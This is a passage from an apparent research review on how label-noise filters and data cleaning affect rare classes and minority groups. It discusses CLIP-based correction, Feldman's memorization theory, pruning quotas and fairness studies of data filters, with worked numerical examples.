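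Most of CARE's advantage over earlier methods comes from CLIP. In a harder test on CIFAR-100, with an imbalance ratio of 100 and 50% noise, RoLT, which doesn't use CLIP, reached 20.1% accuracy, while CLIP without further training reached 64.4%. Training CLIP on the noisy data with an adjustment for class size, but without correcting labels, raised this to 75.3%, and adding CARE raised it to 76.7%. The class-specific lists contribute even less. Compared with uniform lists of four or eight classes, they improved tail-class accuracy by 0.4 to 1.3 points in two tests.

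Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance*, use CLIP's text comparison only when the labels seem unreliable. For each batch of training images, they measure how often CLIP's predictions match the recorded labels. If the share is high enough, the network trains on the recorded labels alone. If it is lower, the network trains on

target = a × recorded label + (1 − a) × CLIP's probabilities

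where a is a random number between 0 and 1 that averages one half. Suppose a picture is correctly labeled mycosis fungoides, and CLIP gives that disease a probability of 0.1 and eczema 0.7. With a at 0.5, the target is 0.55 mycosis fungoides and 0.35 eczema, so the correct label still has the most weight. But the method makes the decision for the batch as a whole. A batch of 128 pictures from the skin dataset would contain only about ten labeled mycosis fungoides, so the eczema labels would largely determine whether CLIP had any influence on them.

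Li and colleagues report gains for head, medium and tail classes at 40% and 50% noise. With 60% noise and an imbalance ratio of 100, their method raised overall CIFAR-100 accuracy from 66.8% to 70.5% for random errors. When all the errors in a class went to one other class, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 49.5%, well below the 64.4% that CLIP achieved without using the labels. On CIFAR-10, the gain for this kind of error was larger, from 63.1% to 74.7%, but CLIP alone achieved 87.2%. When most members of a class have the same wrong label, ignoring the labels can work better than combining them with outside knowledge.

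### Rare in the dataset or rare everywhere

These tests are easier than many real ones because the tail classes are not rare outside the dataset. Researchers made these classes small by deleting images of ordinary things, and CLIP's training data from the web probably included many images of those things. Li and colleagues found that, at an imbalance ratio of 100, CLIP's accuracy on the training images was 66.8% for head classes and 60.6% for tail classes. At a ratio of 10, the two figures were almost the same.

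CLIP can do much worse on things that are uncommon everywhere. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that its accuracy is 60% to 80% on ImageNet as a whole but below 10% for more than ten classes, including the night snake. A filter that kept only labels matching CLIP's prediction would remove more than 90% of the correct examples of such a class. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports that a model's accuracy on a concept rises with the number of examples in its training data, but each equal gain requires multiplying that number by the same factor. Newer models may recognize more rare things, but a user should test a model on the class in question before letting it overrule that class's labels.

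CARE's requirement that two sources agree may not help here. Its proof that agreement makes labels more reliable assumes that the two model-based sources err independently, and that each gives the true class the highest probability on average. But both sources start from CLIP, so if CLIP hardly recognizes mycosis fungoides, both may favor eczema and together replace a correct label. The paper argues that the sources can be weak as long as their predictions differ, and the method still helped when the researchers used weaker models without CLIP. Neither the argument nor that result covers a class on which both sources make the same mistake.

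Sometimes the problem is the class name, not the images. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* proposes replacing each class name with the synonym that appears most often in the model's training text, and training a small classifier on an equal number of retrieved images per class. Both changes could help with a disease that captions usually call something else, but the second works only if enough pictures of the disease exist.

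A filter based on CLIP can discard many correct labels even for common objects. *CLIPCleaner* (2024) used CLIP to select training images from CIFAR-10 with 10% label noise. Of the selected images, 99.7% were correctly labeled, but they included only 70.8% of all the correctly labeled images. In the full set of 50,000, that means discarding about 13,000 correctly labeled images to exclude about 4,900 mislabeled ones. The remaining images may be enough for ten large classes, but losing 29% of the correct images would do more harm in a rare class, and the loss could be much higher if CLIP recognizes that class poorly.

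A pretrained model also doesn't have the patient's biopsy, so it can't identify a case of mycosis fungoides that looks exactly like eczema.

### The need for correctly labeled examples

RoLT, H2E, TABASCO, D-SINK, CARE and the methods of Wu and colleagues and Li and colleagues can all train without a set of examples with checked labels. One version of LEMoN uses such a set to choose its settings. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, Meta-Weight-Net, an older method that learns how much weight to give each training example, used 1,000 correctly labeled examples, spread equally over the classes. Wei and colleagues point out that such a set is hard to obtain. A set that size for the 114 conditions in Fitzpatrick17k would need about nine checked images per condition, or a sixth of the smallest condition's images.

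A user may need checked labels even for a method that trains without them. When Wei and colleagues put RoLT's filter into DivideMix, accuracy peaked at 65.6% during training but fell to 54.1% by the end. To find the best point to stop, the user needs examples with reliable labels, including enough from the rare classes to show whether accuracy on them is rising or falling.

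## What removing flagged examples does to rare classes

Deleting flagged examples can raise accuracy substantially when classes are about the same size. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, tested this in 22 combinations of network, image set and type of label noise. Their filter checks how each example would change a trained network, and flags the example if a different label would make those changes more typical of its class. Deleting the flagged examples and retraining raised accuracy in every case, by 11.6 percentage points on average. Deleting the same number of random examples changed accuracy by no more than two points. When the labels were already correct, deleting the examples the filter flagged changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points.

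None of these tests deliberately made class sizes uneven, though. A rare class has few correct examples, so what happens to each one after the filter flags it matters much more.

### What to do with a flagged example

Suppose a dataset contains 42 pictures of similar-looking rashes, 30 correctly labeled mycosis fungoides and 12 correctly labeled eczema. A noise filter wrongly flags 12 of the mycosis fungoides pictures. For a new picture of such a rash, an ideal classifier gives mycosis fungoides a probability equal to its share of the labels, so its prediction depends on what is done with the flagged pictures.

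| Action on the 12 flagged pictures | Total weight of mycosis fungoides labels | Total weight of eczema labels | Probability of mycosis fungoides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them after a correct review | 30 | 12 | 0.71 |
| Halve their weight | 24 | 12 | 0.67 |
| Delete them | 18 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Relabel them as eczema | 18 | 24 | 0.43 |

Only relabeling makes the classifier favor eczema. Each relabeled picture takes one label from mycosis fungoides and adds one to eczema, so it shifts the balance twice as much as a deletion. Eczema would become the more probable class if the filter relabeled more than 9 of the 30 correct pictures or deleted more than 18 of them.

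Using a flagged picture without its label can have the same effect as deleting or relabeling it. If the picture only helps the network learn general features of skin, the remaining labels are the same as after deletion. But if the networks predict a new label for it, as in DivideMix, that label will often be eczema.

When a flagged example is mislabeled, relabeling it can be the best action, but only if the new label is correct. Li and colleagues checked the labels their method proposed for mislabeled images in 19 settings. The proposed label was correct for 39% to 93% of these images, depending on the setting, with a median of 73%.

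Replacing labels can also help head classes while hurting tail classes. In the *CARE* experiment on CIFAR-100, one correction that treated all classes alike removed more than half of the errors, but accuracy on tail classes still fell slightly, from 78.8% to 78.2%. Accuracy on head classes rose slightly, from 79.6% to 80.6%.

Giving flagged examples less weight is a compromise, because a correctly labeled rare example keeps some influence but so does a mislabeled one. Human review avoids this trade-off only if the reviewer is right. Pickler and colleagues point out that relabeling can miss errors and introduce new ones, as might happen when a doctor relabels a case without the biopsy report.

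### How repeated filtering compounds mistakes

Many methods train a network, filter the data and then train again. If the filter removes correctly labeled examples of a rare class in the first round, the network has fewer examples to learn that class from. It may then give the remaining ones lower probabilities, which leads the filter to remove more of them. Suppose a filter removes 20% of the 50 correctly labeled mycosis fungoides pictures in the first round, 30% of the rest in the second and 40% in the third. That leaves 40 pictures, then 28, then 17. If the filter also removes 2% of 600 eczema pictures in each round, 565 remain, and the imbalance ratio rises from 12 to 33.

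Relabeling can compound mistakes faster than deletion. After the relabeling in the table, an ideal classifier trained on the 42 pictures would give eczema a probability of 0.57. A filter that flags every label other than the most probable class would then flag the other 18 mycosis fungoides pictures, which are all correctly labeled. If the first flagged pictures had been deleted instead, the same filter would keep those 18.

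Yi and colleagues suspect that frequent filtering early in training damages a network's ability to represent tail classes. They give this as the main reason DivideMix and MentorMix, which train for a while before separating the examples, did better in their tests than methods that select examples in every small batch. These methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency. In a test of their own method, H2E, they kept total training fixed and varied the number of filtering rounds. Results were fairly stable from one to four rounds but got worse when the rounds became much shorter, which they attribute to networks still being unstable after so little training.

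As a precaution, a filter can score the whole original dataset again in each round, so that a wrongly removed example can return. This works only if the network can still learn the class from the examples that remain. It would not have helped with the two kinds of skin lesion for which Co-teaching discarded every correctly labeled image.

### Why a single rare example can be worth fitting

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a mathematical reason to keep rare examples even when some may be mislabeled. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed in flight. In a long-tailed dataset, many subpopulations contribute only one example. If that example's label can't be predicted from the rest of the data, a network has to memorize it to classify similar examples correctly later.

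Some of these single examples come from subpopulations that will appear again, while others are outliers, and similar examples will almost never appear again. One example is not enough to tell the two apart. In one of Feldman's cases, the training set has 10,000 examples. Half of the population consists of 5,000 subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000. The other half consists of 50 million subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 100 million.

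Each of the 5,000 more frequent subpopulations has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once in the training data, so about 1,840 of them do. The other half of the population contributes about 5,000 training examples, and nearly all of these are also the only examples from their subpopulations. The training data therefore contains about 6,840 such examples, of which about 1,840 are useful.

Together, the 1,840 subpopulations make up 18.4% of future cases. If there are two equally likely labels and the network ignores all single examples, it has to guess on those cases and gets half of them wrong, which adds 9.2 percentage points to its error. Memorizing the 5,000 outliers brings almost no benefit but does no harm in this model, so the best strategy is to memorize all 6,840 examples.

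Feldman's general result for single examples is

extra error ≥ τ₁ × number of single examples whose labels the network gets wrong

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. In this case τ₁ is about 0.27/10,000, because 27% of the single examples come from the more frequent subpopulations. A network that guesses gets about 3,420 of the single examples wrong, and the product is again about 9.2%.

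A more realistic case uses the Zipf distribution, in which the tenth most common subpopulation is a tenth as frequent as the most common one. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. Feldman calculates that failing to fit them lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points when there are ten equally common classes. Deleting these examples has the same effect, since a network can't memorize examples that aren't in its training data.

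Wrong labels reduce the benefit of fitting an example but don't necessarily remove it. Feldman multiplies the added error from not fitting an example by how much more likely its recorded label is to be right than any other. If a picture labeled mycosis fungoides has a 70% chance of showing that disease and a 30% chance of showing eczema, this margin is 0.4, so fitting it still helps. If the label is probably wrong, the argument no longer supports fitting it. The argument also doesn't support memorizing a truck labeled "frog", because the model can learn the correct label from many other trucks.

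The argument also depends on how frequent the subpopulations are. Feldman shows that ignoring single examples barely increases error if every subpopulation is either well represented or extremely rare. Real subpopulations also share features, so a network may correctly classify an uncommon case without training on one just like it. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes experiments on images and text that support Feldman's theory, but says it is unclear how closely such theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

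### Removing the examples that networks memorize

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by removing memorized examples. They define how much a network memorizes an example as

memorization = P(correct with the example) − P(correct without it)

where "correct" means that the network predicts the example's recorded label, and "with" and "without" refer to its training data. To estimate this, they trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. A high score means that the other examples don't reveal the label. Filters that use predictions from networks not trained on the example would therefore tend to flag these same examples. When Feldman and Zhang looked at the images with high scores, they found a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabeled ones.

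In ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. The memorized images therefore contributed more to accuracy than random ones, even though some were mislabeled.

The harm can also be concentrated in a small part of the test set. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which appeared in only one pair. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most about 2% of the training set, lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

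An ordinary filter would probably do less damage per deletion, because Feldman and Zhang chose the training images for their effect on these test images. The strongest pairs were also mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same set, which would help less with new data. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker effects, and those mostly showed similar-looking images from different sets. Deleting an example can therefore make a network much worse at recognizing the cases most like it, even when the deletion has little effect overall.

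### Noise-handling methods on ten kinds of animals

Yi and colleagues found that methods that help on balanced data can do harm when classes are uneven. They used web photographs of ten easily confused animals, which had real label errors, and a test set with correct labels and equal class sizes. The table shows test accuracy in percent. Nested Co-teaching and JoCoR build on the small-loss rule, while normalized loss changes the loss function without removing any examples. Logit adjustment corrects the network's outputs for class size but not for wrong labels.

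| Method | Balanced | Ratio 20 | Ratio 50 | Ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 81.3 | 66.1 | 59.9 | 53.0 |
| DivideMix | 85.7 | 72.4 | 65.8 | 47.6 |
| Nested Co-teaching | 84.9 | 57.5 | 41.4 | 39.0 |
| JoCoR | not given | 51.3 | 44.0 | 37.2 |
| Normalized loss | 83.2 | 48.2 | 33.5 | 22.1 |
| Logit adjustment | not given | 69.1 | 67.8 | 61.9 |
| Confident learning and logit adjustment | not given | 54.1 | 46.2 | 41.9 |

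DivideMix beat plain training on balanced data and at imbalance ratios of 20 and 50, but did worse at 100. On photographs of 101 kinds of food, it led plain training by 12 points at a ratio of 20 and trailed by 2 at 100. Nested Co-teaching and normalized loss also beat plain training on balanced data, but both already did worse at a ratio of 20.

In the last two rows of the table, which give the most direct evidence about filtering, adding confident learning to logit adjustment lowered accuracy by 15 to 22 points on the animals and about 13 points on the foods. Filtering did better when more labels were wrong. On 100 ImageNet classes with an imbalance ratio of 20, confident learning alone was about two points worse than plain training when 10% of the images were mislabeled ones from the web, but one to two points better when 20% or 30% were.

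The paper gives inconsistent noise rates for the animal and food data. Its text gives about 8% for the animals and 20% for the foods, but its overview of the datasets lists 18.4% for the animals and 8% for the foods. The overview probably has the two swapped, because Li and colleagues also report 18.4% wrong labels for food images from the same source. If so, only about 8% of the animal labels were wrong, and removing errors could help only a little.

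These results also don't show which images each method removed or relabeled. Normalized loss removed none and still had the lowest accuracy, so losing rare examples can't fully explain the low accuracy. The uneven training sets were also smaller than the balanced one (12,406 images at a ratio of 100, compared with 50,000 in the balanced set), so it is safer to compare methods at the same ratio than to compare results across ratios.

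### Gains for some subpopulations and losses for others

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that developed RoLT, looked for similar effects inside classes in *Robust Learning from Noisily Labeled Long-Tailed Data via Fairness Regularizer*. They trained networks on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, with an imbalance ratio of 100 among the 100 narrower kinds of object and 25.6% of labels wrong. For each narrower kind, they compared several methods with plain training.

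No method improved accuracy on every kind of example. Label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes, gave almost zero accuracy on the kinds where plain training scored below 50%, but improved the others. Peer loss, a loss function designed to tolerate wrong labels, tended to do the opposite, lowering accuracy where plain training had done well. Neither method deletes examples, so the uneven effects can come from how a network trains as well as from losing data.

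To measure the effect of removing a whole subpopulation, the researchers also divided CIFAR-10 images into clusters by their embeddings, removed every image in one small cluster, and retrained the network. When 20% of the labels were wrong, the removal changed accuracy on the test clusters more than it did with correct labels, and it affected the network's confidence on more test images. This suggests that a small subpopulation matters more when labels are noisy, which is also when people are most likely to filter. Part of the difference may be that training on noisy labels varies more from run to run.

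Their remedy, the fairness regularizer, keeps all the data and adds a penalty for uneven performance:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ |pᵢ − p|

Here pᵢ is the average probability that the network assigns to the recorded labels in subpopulation i, p is the average over all examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the averages in the skin dataset are 0.90 for eczema and 0.30 for mycosis fungoides, the overall average is about 0.85. Mycosis fungoides then adds 0.55 to the sum and eczema only 0.05, so the network can lower the penalty most by fitting mycosis fungoides better. But the penalty uses recorded labels, so fitting wrong labels in that class also lowers it.

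The regularizer helped in most tests. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise and an imbalance ratio of 100, it raised the accuracy of plain training from 60.0% to 65.1%. But in one CIFAR-100 test, adding it to logit adjustment lowered accuracy from 47.3% to 41.2%. On Clothing1M, where the label errors are real, it improved six methods by only 0.03 to 0.31 points at its default strength.

Small groups also make estimates of pᵢ unstable. With 100 subpopulations and batches of 128 images, each subpopulation averages 1.28 images per batch. Wei and colleagues got better results by using only two groups, a large one and a small one. This makes the estimates more stable, but it no longer protects each rare subpopulation separately.

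### Class quotas from data pruning

Data pruning discards part of a dataset to save computation, and it can eliminate whole classes even when all classes start out the same size. In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found this with a method that keeps the examples whose predicted probabilities vary most during training. When it kept only 10% of CIFAR-100, some classes had no images left. Its average accuracy was still among the best of the pruning methods they compared, so the average alone would not have revealed the problem.

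DRoP, their alternative, lets classes with high error rates keep more of their data. It trains a model on the full dataset, measures its accuracy for each class on held-out examples, and sets

share of class k to keep = d × (error rate of class k) / (average error rate)

where d is the share of the whole dataset to keep, and the average gives larger classes more weight. If the formula asks for more than 100% of a class, DRoP keeps the whole class and takes fewer examples from the others. Within each class, it removes examples at random.

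Suppose a user wants to keep half of the 650 skin pictures, and the error rates are 10% for eczema and 60% for mycosis fungoides. The weighted average error rate is about 14%, so the formula gives a keep rate of 217% for mycosis fungoides. Because the rate can't exceed 100%, DRoP keeps all 50 mycosis fungoides pictures and 275 of the 600 eczema pictures. The imbalance ratio falls from 12 to 5.5.

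When DRoP removed half of CIFAR-100, accuracy on the worst class rose from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than 6 points. DRoP also gave better average and worst-class results than a common pruning method on image datasets with imbalance ratios of 2, 5 and 20. Class quotas also helped when existing pruning scores determined which examples to remove, but choosing at random within each class worked best.

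Noise filters can adopt the idea of limiting how much each class may lose, with stricter limits for classes that the model recognizes poorly. Within those limits, a filter still needs a score to choose which examples to remove, because random removal leaves the share of wrong labels about the same. If 15 of 50 labels in a class are wrong, removing 10 examples at random leaves about 12 errors among 40. Many pruning scores are unsuitable because they favor keeping hard examples, which would include many of the mislabeled ones.

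Class quotas also don't protect a minority within a class. Vysogorets and colleagues improved accuracy on the worst-recognized group in a set of images of water birds and land birds, but their quotas relied on knowing each image's group. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) notes that there is little research on data selection when a dataset's biases are hidden.

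DRoP sets its quotas on the assumption that the model needs the data from classes with high error rates. If the model does badly on a class because most of its training labels are wrong, the quota keeps mislabeled examples in the training set.

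## Whether filters remove more data from minority groups

Context bias and the difficulty of learning from few examples both suggest that filters would remove more data from minority groups, but studies comparing groups have only partly supported this prediction.

### How often cleanlab flags each group

In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024) compared groups in five datasets about people, which range from 1,000 to 378,817 records. In two, the task is to predict from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In two others, it is to predict whether someone has good credit, and in the last, whether someone has heart disease. As in earlier studies, the researchers treated men, white people and people above a certain age as privileged groups, and everyone else as disadvantaged.

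One study ran cleanlab with logistic regression, a simple classifier. In most cases, cleanlab flagged a larger share of the privileged group's records than of the disadvantaged group's. The same was true for groups defined by two attributes, such as white men and Black women. Missing values, by contrast, were more common in the disadvantaged group in four of six comparisons.

A filter can flag a smaller share of a disadvantaged group's records and still remove more of its correct labels, so these results do not mean that cleanlab is safer for disadvantaged groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 records, 100 of them mislabeled. A filter flags 90 errors and 30 correct labels in the privileged group, and 20 errors and 60 correct labels in the disadvantaged group. It flags 12% of the privileged group and 8% of the disadvantaged group, but its false removal rate, the share of the 900 correct labels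 it flags, is 3.3% for the privileged group and 6.7% for the disadvantaged group. It also misses 80 of the disadvantaged group's 100 errors.

Guha and colleagues could not calculate false removal rates because nobody knows the true labels in these datasets. They offer two explanations for their results. Label errors may be spread fairly evenly across groups, or they may be more common in some groups while the detectors are worse at finding them there. They lean toward the second explanation and suspect that detectors mainly find the kinds of errors that affect the majority. They point out that missing values, the only problem in their study that a detector can't overlook, were also the only one clearly more common in disadvantaged groups.

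### Effects on recall and precision

Guha and colleagues also trained and evaluated 26,400 models to see how cleaning the data affected predictions for each group. They used two measures:

recall = people the model correctly approves / all people who should be approved

precision = people the model correctly approves / all people the model approves

*Equal opportunity* means that recall is the same in both groups, and *predictive parity* means that precision is the same.

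A model can have equal precision in two groups but unequal recall, or the reverse. Suppose 100 people in each group would repay a loan. In the privileged group, the bank's model approves 80 of them, along with 20 people who would not repay, so recall and precision are both 80%. In the disadvantaged group, it approves 60 who would repay and 15 who would not, so precision is again 80% but recall is only 60%. If the model then approves another 20 people from the disadvantaged group who would repay and another 25 who would not, recall in that group rises to 80%, but precision falls to 67%.

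The table counts how often cleaning made the gap between groups smaller or larger. For label errors, the researchers flipped each flagged label to the other class. For outliers, they replaced unusually high or low values with a typical value for that column.

| Type of cleaning | Measure | Smaller gap | Larger gap | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping flagged labels (21 cases) | Recall | 17 | 1 | 3 |
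| Flipping flagged labels (21 cases) | Precision | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Replacing outliers (189 cases) | Recall | 7 | 92 | 90 |
| Replacing outliers (189 cases) | Precision | 28 | 45 | 116 |

Flipping labels usually narrowed the gap in recall between groups, but it widened the gap in precision more often than it narrowed it. For groups defined by two attributes, the recall gap shrank in all 12 cases, while the precision gap grew in 8. Accuracy improved in 13 of the 21 single-attribute cases and fell in 5. Those 21 cases amount to fewer than 21 independent tests, because they apply three types of classifier to the same seven pairs of dataset and attribute.

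Replacing outliers widened the recall gap in 48.7% of cases, narrowed it in 3.7%, and lowered accuracy in almost half. The most harmful rule for finding outliers, based on the middle half of each column's values, widened a gap in 50% of cases. Guha and colleagues think this rule wrongly flags many records. This would fit the idea that unusual but correct records matter more to disadvantaged groups, although the study did not test that directly.

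Deleting a correctly labeled example does less harm than flipping its label, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of deletion. The researchers also left the test labels unchanged, so they measured recall and precision against labels that may be wrong.

### Correct records lost by small groups

Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas (2020) measured false removal more directly with Picket, their filter for tabular data. Picket hides one value in a record at a time and trains a network to predict it from the others. It removes records whose values are unusually hard to predict early in training. It also removes records whose values are unusually easy to predict, because records planted by an attacker often are.

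The researchers used census records and a marketing survey of almost 9,000 people. They deliberately corrupted 20% of the records, so they knew which ones they had left alone, and then removed the 20% that each filter found most suspicious. For each attribute, they put the most common values in the majority group until it covered more than 80% of the records, and the remaining values formed the minority group. They compared

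share of clean records kept = clean records kept / all clean records

in the two groups. This share is 1 minus the false removal rate, if "false removal" also covers records with correct values.

The table shows how much higher the false removal rate was for the minority group than for the majority, in percentage points, when the errors were random. A negative number means the majority lost a larger share. The other three filters are general methods for finding outliers.

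| Attribute | Isolation forest | One-class SVM | Robust autoencoder | Picket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language (survey) | 56 | 47 | 8 | 37 |
| Ethnicity (survey) | 18 | 23 | 8 | 6 |
| Race (census) | 45 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Marital status (census) | 31 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Age (survey) | −7 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The minority group lost a larger share of its clean records than the majority group in 84 of 96 comparisons, which covered 12 attributes, two types of error and four filters. Many of the differences were small, and most of Picket's were below 5 percentage points. But with three of the four filters, the difference was large for speakers of uncommon languages. Picket's difference for language grew from 37 to 48 points when the errors followed a systematic pattern.

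All four filters flag unusual records, and in these datasets the group attribute is part of the record. An uncommon language is hard to predict from someone's other answers, so that answer alone probably makes the record look suspicious. The choice of score also seems to matter a great deal, since isolation forest had a gap of 45 points for race, while the other three had gaps of 3 to 5.

This is stronger evidence of false removal than the cleanlab counts, but it concerns a different kind of filter. Liu and colleagues corrupted the values that describe a person and left the labels unchanged. A filter that checks whether a label fits the rest of the record might produce smaller or different gaps between groups.

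### A filter against memorization

In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) tested a filter meant to protect privacy. If a network memorizes an example, an outsider may be able to tell that the example was in the training data, so the filter scores examples during training and removes the ones that stand out most. The scores the researchers tried are similar to those in noise filters, and include how strongly an example would change the network and how far its recorded label falls behind another class. In one test on CIFAR-10, the filter removed about 75% of the 500 images that the researchers had given random labels.

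To compare groups, the researchers used ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits that the network has to classify as even or odd. Most even digits are red and most odd digits are blue, so blue even digits and red odd digits are the minorities. The researchers varied the size of these minorities and added no label errors for this test, so nearly every removed example should be correctly labeled. Each range in the table covers both classes. The last column is calculated from the removal rates, assuming the classes are equal in size.

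| Minority share of images | Minority images removed | Majority images removed | Minority share of removed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 1.1–1.2% | 30% |
| 5% | 21.4–27.6% | 0.3–0.6% | 74% |
| 10% | 8.6–12.2% | 0.5–0.8% | 64% |
| 15% | 5.4–7.9% | 0.6–0.9% | 61% |
| 25% | 3.2–4.3% | 0.8–1.1% | 57% |

By the same calculation, the filter removed about 1.65% of all images in every version of the dataset. This helps to explain why the smallest minority disappeared completely. Deleting a minority that makes up 0.5% of the images takes less than a third of those removals, while the same number of removals can delete only a small part of a minority that makes up 25%. Even at 25%, a minority image was about four times as likely to be removed as a majority one, though Modi and colleagues describe the effect as mild when the minority is large enough. The removals also reduced the network's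 performance on the minorities more than on the majorities.

Modi and colleagues argue that this bias is "in some sense definitional", since any method that prevents memorization has to act on the examples that networks memorize. As evidence that these are often minority examples, they trained networks without the filter and tested how easily an outsider could tell whether one particular image was in the training data. They used a ratio, which is roughly how often a test detects the image when it was in the training data, divided by how often the test gives a false alarm. A ratio of 1 would mean that the test is no better than guessing. The ratio was about 3.1 for a minority image and 1.04 for a majority image (the paper reports their logarithms, 1.145 and 0.043).

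The argument is reasonable for a privacy filter, but "definitional" is too strong because the definition of memorization does not mention groups. Networks memorize minority examples more often because there are fewer similar examples to learn from, and this effect depends on the data and the network. The comparison also used only one image from each group, at a single minority size.

The argument does not justify the same removals by a noise filter. A blue 4 labeled "even" is correctly labeled, so a noise filter should keep it. The result still suggests that a filter using a similar score may remove the same images. ColoredMNIST is an extreme case, though, because color predicts the label almost perfectly when the minority is smallest, and few real attributes are so closely tied to a label.

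### Matching images to captions

Developers of large image models filter web data on a much larger scale. They often use CLIP to compare each image with its caption and remove pairs whose embeddings are not similar enough. This is closely related to label cleaning, because the caption acts as a label and the filter checks whether it fits the image.

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that developed D-SINK, tested this filter in *Who's in and who's out?* on 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp, a public benchmark for data filtering. Like DataComp's creators, they kept the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity. The data does not record who appears in the images, so they estimated groups from words in the captions, face-analysis software, and the websites the images came from.

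The filter removed 52% of English captions, which made up 35.5% of the data. Since it removed 70% of all image-caption pairs, it must have removed about 80% of captions in other languages. The researchers expected the filter to keep more English captions because CLIP learned from English captions. For the same reason, CLIP may give a low score to an accurate caption in Thai, much as it may fail to recognize a rare disease.

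Removal rates differed less between groups of faces, and the differences did not all favor the majority. In images with one face, the software classified 42.1% more faces as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterward. When gender was estimated by a second method, the filter removed about 75% of female faces and 72% of male ones. Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification" because the filter makes an existing shortage worse.

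The results for race did not follow that pattern. The filter's removal rate was highest for images that CLIP associated with Asian faces, followed by white, Latino and Black faces. White faces made up 66.8% of these images, yet the filter removed them at a higher rate than Latino or Black faces. It removed 65% of the images associated with Black men and 71% of those associated with Black women, compared with about 74% of faces overall.

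The answer also depends on how a study identifies a group. Although the filter removed slightly more female faces than male ones, it kept 61% of captions containing "woman" or "women", about twice the average for all captions. These captions are in English and are likely to describe something visible in the picture, which may be why so many passed. Captions with words for LGBTQ+ identities passed much less often than captions with other identity words. The results also tended to match stereotypes. Captions with words such as "technology" or "career" passed more often when they mentioned men than when they mentioned women. This looks like context bias, since an accurate caption may score lower when it describes a less common combination.

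Hong and colleagues did not check whether each caption was accurate, so they could not measure false removal. Many captions on the web are poor. They cite a survey of popular websites in which 10.9% of home page image captions were not descriptive, such as "image" or "blank". If pictures of one group come more often from sites with careful captions, even a perfect filter would keep a larger share of them. Stock photo sites, which depend on good descriptions, had by far the highest pass rate of any type of website. The estimates of race and gender may also be less accurate for some groups than for others.

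### Filters for quality and unwanted words

Text filters usually select pages by their content rather than by whether a label is correct. A quality filter keeps pages that resemble a chosen collection, such as Wikipedia, or that follow rules about length and repetition. A blocklist removes pages that contain certain words. Results from these filters therefore show how filtering can affect groups, but not how often a filter mistakes rare examples for mislabeled ones.

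The largest gap comes from the blocklist used to filter C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that it removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A statistical model trained on tweets and census data estimated each document's dialect. After filtering, 0.07% of the documents were in African American English. The removal rates imply that the share was about 0.11% before filtering, so the blocklist worsened a severe shortage that already existed. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American Language is still often underrepresented in newer public collections.

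Quality filters have less predictable effects. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves. The filters generally kept a larger share of individuals' pages than of organizations' pages, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organizations can afford professional writers. One set of rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organizations' pages. The same rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% of those from Northern Europe.

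Filters that check whether a page is in English had larger regional gaps. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Topic explains part of this, because many of the Eastern Asian pages advertised products, and the filters gave such pages low scores. But after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic, length and other factors, Asian pages still had the lowest scores on every English filter. They found that the filters sometimes failed to recognize English text with many foreign names, and that some pages included a translation into another language. The first problem resembles wrongly removing a rare example, since the page is in English but looks unusual.

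Lucy and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's economic output and the scores of its web pages, but they cite an earlier study of high school newspapers in which GPT-3's quality filter gave higher scores to text from wealthier, more educated and urban areas. They did not measure race or gender, because people seldom state these on their websites and guessing them risks mistakes.

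More recent results are also mixed. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared filters by the people mentioned in the text they removed and found that quality filters most affected mentions of men. The removal of toxic text does not fully explain this, because most toxic text passed the filters. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examined a filter for attractive images and found that stricter filtering made the data depend on fewer websites. The 25 most common sites supplied about 36% of images at a low cut-off and 52% at a high one. Groups that seldom appear on those sites could therefore make up a smaller share of the data, even if the filter treated all faces alike.

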